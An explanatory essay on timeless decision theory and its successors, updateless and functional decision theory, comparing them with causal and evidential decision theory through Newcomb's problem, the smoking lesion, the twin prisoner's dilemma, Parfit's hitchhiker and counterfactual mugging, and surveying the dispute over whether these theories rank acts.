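# Timeless decision theory and the dispute over whether it is a decision theory

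## Expected utility, Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, and set out in a 2010 report. Under TDT, an agent should decide as if she were fixing the output of the abstract computation that her reasoning carries out, wherever that computation occurs. It occurs in her own head and perhaps also in the head of someone predicting her choice. TDT has two successors. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai, an agent should follow the policy that she would have judged best before observing anything. Functional decision theory (FDT), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recasts TDT in terms of mathematical functions. Supporters offer these timeless theories as rivals to the two standard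 ones, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Some critics reply that they are not rivals, because a decision theory ranks acts and these theories rank something else, such as dispositions or algorithms.

Both sides of that dispute take for granted the theory of expected utility and a small stock of imaginary cases.

### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Her acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. The states are rain and no rain, which she can't control but which affect the result. An act and a state together determine an outcome, in which she is wet, dry but encumbered, or dry and unencumbered. She has a probability for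 each state, which theorists often interpret as her degree of confidence in it, and a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how strongly she prefers it to the others.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 10 for staying dry without one. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice. The distances between the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities were 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes would be ranked the same, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Utility need not measure money or selfish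 advantage, although the cases below follow the common practice of using dollars to represent it.

An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so one probability for rain is enough. Other choices are less simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that if he is going to pass his exam, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. He has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing. The formula therefore has to use the probability of each outcome *if* the agent does the act:

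EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o of the act A. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present EDT, CDT and their own theory as three readings of the "if" in the formula, and agree with their opponents about the rest of it.

### Acts, dispositions, policies and decision functions

Much of the later argument is about whether a theory should evaluate acts, dispositions or policies. The walker's act is what she does on one occasion, such as taking the umbrella this morning. Her disposition is a standing tendency to take it under grey skies, which she has even on sunny days and in her sleep. A policy assigns an act to every observation she might make, including skies she will never see. For example, one policy is to take the umbrella if the sky is grey or it is already raining, and to leave it if the sky is clear.

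Her decision function is more abstract. It is the mathematical function from situations to acts that she computes when she reasons from her beliefs and desires to a choice. A function has no location, just as addition isn't located inside a particular calculator. Her brother, who knows how she thinks, might work through the same considerations at his desk and conclude that she has taken the umbrella. If he reasons exactly as she does, they have both computed the same function on the same input.

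Verdicts on these things can differ. Always carrying an umbrella may be an excellent habit for a forgetful person, even if carrying one on a particular cloudless morning is pointless.

### Two readings of "if"

EDT reads "if" as "given the news that". The probability in the formula is the ordinary conditional probability, P(o | A), which equals P(o and A) divided by P(A):

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

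On this theory, an act is choiceworthy to the extent that the agent would be glad to learn she had done it. The value of an act A is undefined when P(A) is zero, so an agent cannot evaluate an act she is certain she will not do.

CDT reads "if" as a question about what the act would bring about. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin from the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. They use the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then o would happen". Other causal theorists avoid such conditionals, because there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed had someone tossed it. The philosopher David Lewis worked instead with dependency hypotheses. Each of these, K, is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally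 on what she does now:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

Here the weights P(K) are the same for every act, so any evidence an act provides about which hypothesis is true does not count in its favour.

A further version, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, matters most for what follows, because FDT borrows its machinery. Pearl represents causes by a graph of arrows. Take low air pressure, which moves the needle of a barometer and also brings rain: one arrow runs from pressure to needle, another from pressure to rain. Someone who *sees* the needle drop should expect rain, since a low needle is evidence of low pressure. Someone who *pushes* the needle down with a finger should not. Pearl models the push by setting the needle's value by hand, deleting the arrow that leads into it, and recalculating only what lies downstream. Nothing lies downstream of the needle, so rain keeps its old probability.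 This operation is an intervention, written do(needle = low). CDT treats the agent's act as the variable she sets by hand:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | do(A)) × U(o)

EDT and CDT recommend the same act in most everyday decisions. Studying for an exam, for example, both causes passing and is evidence of passing, so both theories recommend it. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

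### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. He asked readers to imagine having enormous confidence in a being's power to predict their choices. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and gone. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

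| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

On EDT, the agent asks how likely the box is to be full given each choice. If she takes one box, the chance is 99%, and the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If she takes both, the chance is 1%, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she should take one box.

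For CDT, the graph has the same shape as the barometer's. Arrows run from the agent's predisposition to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. Setting the act by hand deletes the arrow from predisposition to act and leaves the contents of the box alone. Let p be her probability that the box is full. One box is worth p × $1,000,000. Two boxes are worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000, whatever p is. The table gives the same result without using probabilities, since the lower figure is $1,000 larger in each column. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

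Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated that with these sums the two theories conflict as soon as the agent thinks the predictor's average reliability exceeds 0.5005, slightly better than a coin toss. Causal theorists hold that the conflict remains even if the predictor is perfect, because an agent who is certain to find the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

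### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion, a case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, has turned many people against EDT, even though the large sums that one-boxers collect in Newcomb's problem seem to favor it. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes those who have it love smoking, and it also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000.

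To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. By EDT's formula, smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 and refraining is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, and by EDT she should refrain. In CDT's calculation, her chance of having the lesion is the same whether or not she smokes. If that chance is one half, she has an even chance of escaping cancer whatever she does, so smoking is worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000.

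CDT seems clearly right in this case. The agent either has the lesion or does not, and giving up a pleasure will not remove it. If she refrains, she loses enjoyment worth $1,000 and gains only reassuring evidence about her arteries.

Evidential theorists respond with what philosophers call the tickle defence. The lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. An agent who can feel that want already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more: given the want, cancer is equally likely whether or not she smokes. EDT therefore lets her smoke. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the defence, which also leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the agent's beliefs and desires explain both her choice and the prediction. Its weakness is that it requires self-knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that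 some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, or how these produce their choices, and that a decision theory should give them good advice too.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that EDT is mistaken, but they concede that the smoking lesion is a poor way to show it, because the agent has to be strangely ignorant of her own tastes. Also, in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters them from smoking would not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to abandon the example, and they offer others. In one, an agent may take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has struck her. Under EDT she therefore takes the $1, and her belief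 about herself comes true. This seems a cleaner objection than the lesion, though it relies on an agent who begins with an odd belief about what she will do.

Gibbard and Harper saw Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion as versions of the same problem. In each, something the agent cannot affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides about a sure thousand. They argued that a consistent person must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. The timeless theories reject this requirement. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky endorses one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but the causal answer in a close variant of the lesion case. One of his reasons for treating the two differently is that a CDT agent would do the same if she could choose early enough. She would gladly commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because that would cause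 the box to be full, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke.

### The twin, the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Three more cases recur in the literature. The first is the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, in which two people who reason in the same way must each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT advises defection, since neither twin can influence the other and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other does. EDT advises cooperation, because each twin's choice is evidence that the other will choose the same, so each can expect $1,000,000 if they cooperate and $1,000 if they defect.

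Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. One good way to predict whether a person will take the thousand is to put a replica of her in the same position and watch. The other prisoner is a more or less accurate replica, and it makes no difference whether anyone treats the replica's choice as a prediction. Lewis himself would have defected. Dilemmas between people who think somewhat alike are common, so his argument makes Newcomb's problem a little more realistic.

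In the other two cases EDT and CDT give the same advice, and agents who follow it do badly. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a driver whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. A stranger could take him home, and the driver promises a reward on arrival. However, the driver never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he cannot lie convincingly. Both know that he would have no reason to pay once home, so he spends the night in the desert. Parfit used the case against the theory that each person has most reason to do whatever is best for himself. Decision theorists have since added numbers to the story and used it against CDT and EDT. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, being left behind means death, which is treated as equivalent to losing $1,000,000. Rescue costs $1,000, to be withdrawn from a cash machine in the city, and the stranger can detect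 lies with 99% accuracy.

Suppose the agent has reached the city. Paying will not cause a rescue that has already happened, so under CDT she should keep the money. She should also keep it under EDT, because she already knows that she is safe. Paying would give her no further evidence of her survival and would leave her $1,000 poorer. An agent who can foresee this reasoning cannot sincerely promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her. If the 99% figure holds for sincere promises as well as for lies, a person who would pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who would not pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

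The transparent Newcomb problem removes the hitchhiker problem's promise and moral overtones. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor has filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees both boxes full. Taking both yields $1,001,000, and taking only box B yields $1,000,000. An agent who follows CDT or EDT takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so people who follow either theory almost always find box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with the full box in place of the rescue, although many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. An agent who follows their theory pays the driver and takes only box B.

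### Whether irrationality can pay

Causal theorists have known since the 1970s that they win less money in Newcomb's problem than one-boxers, and they have a settled reply. Lewis argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was not there when they chose, and that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He took the moral from Gibbard and Harper, who had written that a good predictor who richly rewards irrationality will make sure that the irrational are rich.

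Lewis did not think that this would persuade a convinced one-boxer, and he explained why it need not. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. Anyone who believes him must regard that choice as very good news, and then EDT recommends it. So no predictor can openly promise riches for such choices, and the one-boxer can go on denying that irrationality was rewarded. Lewis called the result a standoff. The evidential theorist's position is harder to defend when the boxes are transparent, because the agent then learns what is in the box before she chooses, and followers of EDT end up as poor as followers of CDT.

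Parfit defended a more general form of the causal theorists' reply, using a case he called Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber can only flee. Parfit held that taking the drug is rational although what the man does under its influence is not, and he called this "rational irrationality". He treated the hitchhiker case in the same way. Under a theory of self-interest, the stranded driver should become trustworthy if he can, but handing over the reward is still irrational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argued this against David Gauthier, who held that acting on an advantageous disposition is itself rational.

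Many causal theorists can say the same of Newcomb's problem, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to act on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a two-boxer may have prepared badly for the problem and still choose rationally once she faces it. Chappell made this distinction for Yudkowsky's readers on LessWrong in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. Yudkowsky had written that the two-boxer envies only the one-boxer's choice. Chappell answered that the two-boxer envies the one-boxer's disposition, which got the box filled, and would still rather take both boxes if hers were full.

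The timeless theorists refuse to separate the two verdicts in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that someone could build a problem that rewards people for using a foolish method of choosing, for instance by paying only those who pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But they reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, which is up to the agent, and not to how the agent decides. On their view, an agent who would do better with a disposition to take one box should take one box.

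## What timeless decision theory tells an agent to do

To recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case, a theory needs a general rule that treats a predictor differently from a lesion. Yudkowsky gave a one-sentence version of the rule in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post of August 2009: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

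### From superrationality to the 2010 report

Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, traces the idea to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's notion of superrationality. Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma are all perfectly rational and know this about one another. The game looks the same to each of them, so the same choice is right for all of them, and they will all make it. That rules out outcomes where one player cooperates and another defects. Each player only has to compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting, so she cooperates.

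This argument depends on symmetry, so it does not apply when a player's opponent reasons only somewhat as she does, or when an agent faces a predictor, whose task differs from the agent's. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality, to which he adds causal graphs meant to cover these cases.

In July 2009 Yudkowsky posted a list of problems that timeless decision theory (TDT) did not solve, but he had not yet explained the theory, and LessWrong readers knew it mainly by name. The next month Wei Dai, who saw "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish soon, combined ideas from the forum into an alternative and posted it as *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky then wrote *Ingredients*, which he described as a list of starting ideas that a well-prepared reader could use to rebuild TDT. The 2010 report is much longer, but it also puts off a formal statement of the algorithm.

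### What "timeless" means

The word "timeless" comes from a view of choice that Yudkowsky had been developing since 2008 in posts about physics and free will. In the 2010 report, he argues that a choice determines the future without changing it. To change, something has to be one way at one time and another way later, and next Tuesday's lunch will only ever be one meal. Someone who decides on soup does not replace a sandwich that was already there. An agent can no more change next Tuesday's lunch than she can change the contents of a box that a predictor filled yesterday. So the fact that she cannot change something does not show that it is independent of her decision.

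Causal theorists can accept all of this and still hold that a choice determines only what it causes, which lies in the future. TDT also needs the claim that a prediction and a choice can both depend on the output of one computation, and that this output is the same whenever it is computed, so no signal has to travel back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the output to a sum. It makes no sense to imagine 6,288 + 1,048 changing from one week to the next. Likewise, they think an agent should not imagine that her decision function could return one answer when a competent predictor works it out and another when she does, given the same input.

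### Adding a computation to the causal graph

An ordinary causal graph has no node for the result of a computation. Yudkowsky argues that this leads to mistakes even when nobody is making a decision. Suppose that two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are about to multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows exactly how each machine works and what state it starts in, but she has not done the multiplication herself. By the usual rules for causal graphs, once she knows everything that influences the two displays, seeing one should not change what she expects the other to show. Yet if she learns that the display on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

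In Altair's version, Mayan engineers built one calculator and mapmakers in Song-dynasty China built the other, so neither machine could have influenced the other. Both compute the same long product, and someone who has not done the multiplication should give a probability of one half to a certain digit being even. After she sees an odd digit on the Chinese machine, her probability that the Mayan machine shows an even one should be close to zero, but the ordinary graph leaves it at one half. Adding the machines' physical states to the graph, with a common cause behind them, does not help, because the displays become independent again once she knows those states. She also cannot treat the two displays as a single variable, because one of the machines might be faulty.

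Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the correct result of the multiplication, with an arrow from it to each display. The observer learns about this node as she would about a hidden cause. If two of three slightly unreliable calculators show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, she will conclude that the product is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator is wrong.

An agent who follows TDT applies the same idea to her own reasoning, since her deliberation is also a computation whose result she does not yet know. Let L be its output. The procedure is then roughly as follows:

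1. She draws a causal graph of her situation and takes account of what she knows about her own starting point, including the beliefs and desires that she brings to the decision.
2. She adds a node for L, and draws an arrow from it to every physical process that runs the computation. One of these processes produces her own act.
3. For each act A that is open to her, she sets L to A by hand, deletes any arrows that lead into L, and recalculates everything downstream.
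4. She uses the resulting probabilities to work out the expected utility of each A, and does the act for which it is highest.

In the notation used for the standard theories, this comes to:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | do(L = A)) × U(o)

Pearl's version of CDT has do(A) where this formula has do(L = A). The formula seems circular, because L is the output of the computation in which the agent evaluates it, so she seems to need her answer before she can work it out. Yudkowsky solves this by having her suppose each possible answer in turn, without running her own reasoning inside itself. He borrows a technique from the logician Kurt Gödel that lets a formula refer to itself. All but one of her suppositions will be mathematically false, which causes serious trouble for the theory.

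### The three cases

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from L to the agent's act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the predictor needs only an accurate mental representation of the agent's decision function, not a line-by-line copy of her reasoning, so the agent in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind. Box B is full with probability 0.99 if the agent sets L to "one box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "both boxes". The expected values are therefore $990,000 and $11,000, as under EDT, and she takes one box.

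When she plays against her twin, arrows run from L to both prisoners' acts. Setting L to "cooperate" gives her $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" gives her $1,000, so she cooperates. The graph also covers a less perfect twin, who runs the same computation with probability r and otherwise chooses independently of her. By cooperating she gives up $1,000 and gains an expected r × $1,000,000, so she should cooperate whenever r is above 0.001. If an unrelated prisoner would toss a coin, the two prisoners make the same choice 50.05% of the time at this threshold. Lewis found that EDT and CDT begin to conflict in Newcomb's problem at the same reliability.

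In the smoking lesion, no arrow runs from L to the lesion. The lesion may well influence which computation the agent runs, by giving her a taste for smoking, but she has already taken her tastes into account in the first step. Her chance of having the lesion is therefore the same whether she sets L to "smoke" or "refrain". If that chance is one half, smoking is worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000, as under CDT. If she concludes from her craving that the chance is 90%, the figures fall to $109,000 and $108,000, so smoking is still better by $1,000. Yudkowsky's 2010 report reaches the same kind of verdict about a gene that makes people like chewing gum and also gives them throat abscesses.

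The table gives the act that each theory recommends and the margin by which it comes out ahead.

| | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box, by $979,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 | One box, by $979,000 |
| Twin dilemma | Cooperate, by $999,000 | Defect, by $1,000 | Cooperate, by $999,000 |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain, by $979,000 | Smoke, by $1,000 | Smoke, by $1,000 |

TDT's verdicts depend on where the agent draws the arrows in her causal graph. She puts the prediction downstream of L because the predictor works out what she will decide. A lesion doesn't do this, so she doesn't put it downstream of L. The description of an imaginary case usually makes clear where the arrows go. Yudkowsky admitted in *Ingredients* that the theory was incomplete for harder cases, such as when one computation reasons abstractly about another without simulating it exactly.

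### Outputs and dispositions

TDT's formula contains both a probability and an intervention, so the common description of TDT as dealing in dispositions rather than probabilistic interventions cannot be right as it stands. A TDT agent and a CDT agent set different variables, but Altair notes that once the new node is in place, the rest of the calculation is the same.

That variable is the output of a computation, which also makes it different from a disposition. A disposition to take one box belongs to a particular person at a particular time. She might have acquired it from her parents, and she could lose it after a blow to the head. Another person who behaves the same way has his own disposition. The output of a computation has no location and is the same for everyone who runs that computation on the same input. She could easily have grown up with different habits, but the output could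 not have been different, any more than a sum could.

Yudkowsky treats the agent's psychology as part of the background. On his view, factors such as education and upbringing determine which person is making the decision, and the decision is then up to that person. Her upbringing enters the procedure at the first step, as part of her starting point, and her decision enters at the third. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction. Their agent asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" rather than what would happen if she used another method of deciding.

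The twin dilemma shows that the distinction affects what the agent does. Someone who asks which disposition would have the best effects if she had it would want to be a one-boxer, since the predictor examines her before filling the box. But she would want to be a defector when she faces her twin, because her disposition does not influence the twin's. Under TDT she cooperates, because L settles both her choice and her twin's. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related objection to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). An agent who follows FDT considers what would happen if FDT in general recommended an act, which includes what other followers of FDT would do as well as what she would do.

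Still, the common description is partly right. An agent whose computation returns "one box" for Newcomb's problem has a disposition to take one box. When she sets L, she settles what she would do wherever the same situation arises, even if a predictor only imagines it. In that respect L is more like a standing tendency than a single act.

Yudkowsky calls the value of L the "Platonic" output of the computation, after Plato's view that abstract objects exist outside space and time, but he denies that the theory requires any such realm. Altair defines the node more modestly, as representing the uncertainty that the person drawing the graph has about some logical fact. One can easily accept that definition without accepting TDT. The calculator example shows that such a node helps an observer make predictions, but defenders of TDT need a further argument to show that an agent may set the node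 directly and count whatever follows as a result of her decision.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, described a case that is now the standard objection to TDT among people who otherwise sympathise with it. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She learns all this only when the coin has landed tails and Omega asks for the money. She will never meet Omega again.

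Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If she had known about the game in advance, she would gladly have committed to paying. But now that the coin has landed, paying will only make her $100 poorer. Nesov asked whether paying for a purely counterfactual benefit could count as winning.

An agent who follows TDT refuses to pay because, according to LessWrong's entry on the theory, she updates on what she has observed before she calculates expected utilities. Setting L to "pay" affects what Omega would have predicted had the coin landed heads, but she has seen tails, so she gives heads a probability of zero and the $10,000 adds nothing to the expected value of paying. Paying is therefore worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. An older LessWrong page, *Counterfactual mugging*, describes TDT's answer as one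 that "seems undefined", and adds that Yudkowsky has argued for paying if Omega makes such offers repeatedly. Repetition makes the problem much easier, because paying now can help the agent in the next round. Yudkowsky did not claim to have solved the one-off case, and wrote in *Ingredients* that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems.

An agent following TDT refuses here but pays in Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky lists among the cases that TDT gets right. Yet the hitchhiker has also seen how things turned out, since he is already in the city. Yudkowsky's formula suggests why the two cases differ. The rescue is downstream of L, because the stranger's decision to stop depended on whether the hitchhiker would pay. When the hitchhiker sets L to "keep the money", he therefore has to recalculate whether he was rescued. The coin is not downstream of L, so it stays tails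 whatever value the agent gives L.

Dai's proposal, which became UDT, leaves out the updating. He asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that receives a string of data X containing all its memories and observations and returns an output Y. The physical world is also a program, or one of several possible programs, and it calls S at various points. For each possible Y, S estimates how these programs would run if it returned Y on input X, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. Even when its observations conflict with a world, S does not set that world's probability to zero. If such a world would be the same whatever S returned on input X, S can ignore it. In the mugging, the world where the coin lands heads depends on what S would return on tails, so S has to take it into account.

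Dai wrote the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If S pays when asked and Omega predicts accurately, the agent ends up with nothing in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent has $100 in both branches. Paying therefore yields $4,950 more on average, which matches Nesov's figure.

An agent that does not update can still respond to what it sees, because it can return different outputs for different inputs. It judges each output by its effects across all the worlds it started with. To show how such an agent can learn, Dai described an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw S states the probability of red and is scored for accuracy. The best output is the proportion of red balls remaining, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red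 ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated in the usual way would give the same answers.

In this first version, S chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai revised the theory in February 2010 so that S chooses a whole policy. The revision helps when several copies of S receive different inputs and have to coordinate. For example, suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees the number 2, and both win a prize only if they pick different letters. A policy such as "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2" solves the problem, but a copy that considers only its own input has no reason to pick one letter over the other.

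### Functional decision theory and how the three theories relate

Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT's rule as:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's set of probabilities, x is what she has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. G is her graph of what depends on what, which includes nodes for mathematical functions. "argmaxₐ" picks out the act a with the highest expected value. On the right-hand side, FDT(P, G, x) is a node in the agent's graph that represents the output of FDT for someone with her beliefs and observations. It plays the part that L plays in TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between this function and the physical systems that compute it "subjunctive dependence", to distinguish it from both causation and mere correlation. They think it holds more weakly when a predictor is fallible, just as one calculator is still a good guide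 to another that might occasionally err.

In FDT's rule, the observation x appears only as an input to the function. CDT's matching rule also conditions on having observed x, which removes every outcome that conflicts with it. Because FDT's rule lacks this condition, an agent can give weight to outcomes that she knows did not happen, and if she applies the rule literally to the counterfactual mugging, she pays. LessWrong's entry nonetheless describes FDT as a general framework that leaves open whether an agent should first update on what she observes.

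According to the same entry, the three theories do not fit neatly into a single line of descent. Dai declined an invitation to co-author the paper on FDT, which was an attempt to set out what TDT and UDT had in common. The paper had kept Yudkowsky's idea that the output of a computation works much like a cause, while Dai had intended UDT to be much closer to EDT. In his original post, S forms beliefs about what would likely follow, mathematically, from its returning a given output, without using a graph or cutting arrows.

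| | What the agent evaluates | How she works out what would follow | Does she update first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | The output of her computation in her present situation | By intervening on that output | Yes |
| UDT | A policy for every observation | By drawing out its logical consequences | No |
| FDT | The output of FDT, given her beliefs and observations | By intervening on that output | Not in the 2017 rule |

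*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a tidier classification, based on whether an agent updates and whether she calculates expected utility evidentially, causally or functionally. That gives six theories, and TDT is the functional one with updating. Another, updateless CDT, is roughly the theory of an agent who chooses the policy with the best causal effects. She takes one box but defects in the prisoner's dilemma, much like the person who asked which disposition would serve her best. The paper also finds that functional and evidential theories disagree about some uncontroversial problems if agents update, but apparently not if they don't. If that is right, examples alone may not settle the difference between Dai and Yudkowsky.

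### Reception in academic philosophy

TDT appeared only on LessWrong and as a report from Yudkowsky's institute. FDT reached the philosophy journals, with some difficulty. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT paper for one of them and recommended that the editors accept a resubmission after major revisions. The paper had already gone through one round of revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz was not convinced by FDT, but he wrote that this was not his reason for asking for revisions, since papers rarely convince him. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, poorly connected to the existing literature and short of coherent arguments for its main claims.

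Schwarz criticized Yudkowsky and Soares for sometimes asking what would happen if the agent took one box, and sometimes what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Suppose the agent faces transparent boxes and can see that box B is empty. In ordinary English, if she took only that box, she would get nothing. But if FDT recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have put a million in it. Schwarz advised them to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently and to state the theory entirely in terms of what FDT recommends. He also wanted an account of how an agent is supposed to reason from a mathematical falsehood.

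Levinstein and Soares (2020) published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. They present new counterexamples to both EDT and CDT, including one in which the best act is causally dominated, and offer FDT as a theory that handles them.

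## The case for calling it a decision theory

Levinstein and Soares sum up FDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." A critic could read this as an admission that the theory does not evaluate acts. FDT's defenders answer that it tells an agent which act to perform, just as CDT and EDT do, and that it describes more accurately what she determines when she decides.

### Choosing an output

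Someone deliberating about Newcomb's problem does not yet know what she will conclude. Her reasoning settles the conclusion, and her physical act follows from it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the conclusion as the output of her decision function, so on their view a theory that ranks possible outputs ranks the options she is choosing between. They borrow Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens, under which a word that appears twice on a page is one type with two tokens. A CDT agent considers changing a token, her own act on this occasion, while an FDT agent considers changing the type, and any good prediction of her act changes with it. They argue that varying the act alone is like imagining that a working calculator gives the wrong sum.

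Every output names an act, so a ranking of outputs is also a ranking of acts. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas, CDT and FDT use the same list of acts but evaluate each act under a different supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem of James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences and conditional beliefs satisfy certain axioms will want to maximize expected utility, but it leaves open how to imagine doing each act. Joyce described EDT and CDT as differing about the "epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", and they offer FDT as a third perspective. If they are right, FDT is a theory of acts in the same sense as CDT. That would not make FDT a good theory, since the theorem fits EDT equally well and they reject EDT.

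They also deny that FDT ranks whole methods of deciding. They describe a variant that does, in which the agent goes through a list of decision functions, asks how well she would do with each, and imitates the best. But the function she actually uses is the one that goes through the list, which is not itself on the list, and Newcomb's predictor predicts that function. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her as if her actual function behaved like the one she was considering. She would then be supposing that a function returns something it does not, which the variant was meant to avoid.

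Levinstein and Soares base their argument on the agent's freedom. She is free to cooperate with her twin or to defect, so she controls what her algorithm returns. Her twin runs the same algorithm, so she also controls what her twin's algorithm returns. A causal theorist is likely to resist the second step. He can agree that deliberation settles a function's output but hold that the agent settles it only in her own head, much as pressing the keys of one calculator has no effect on the display of another.

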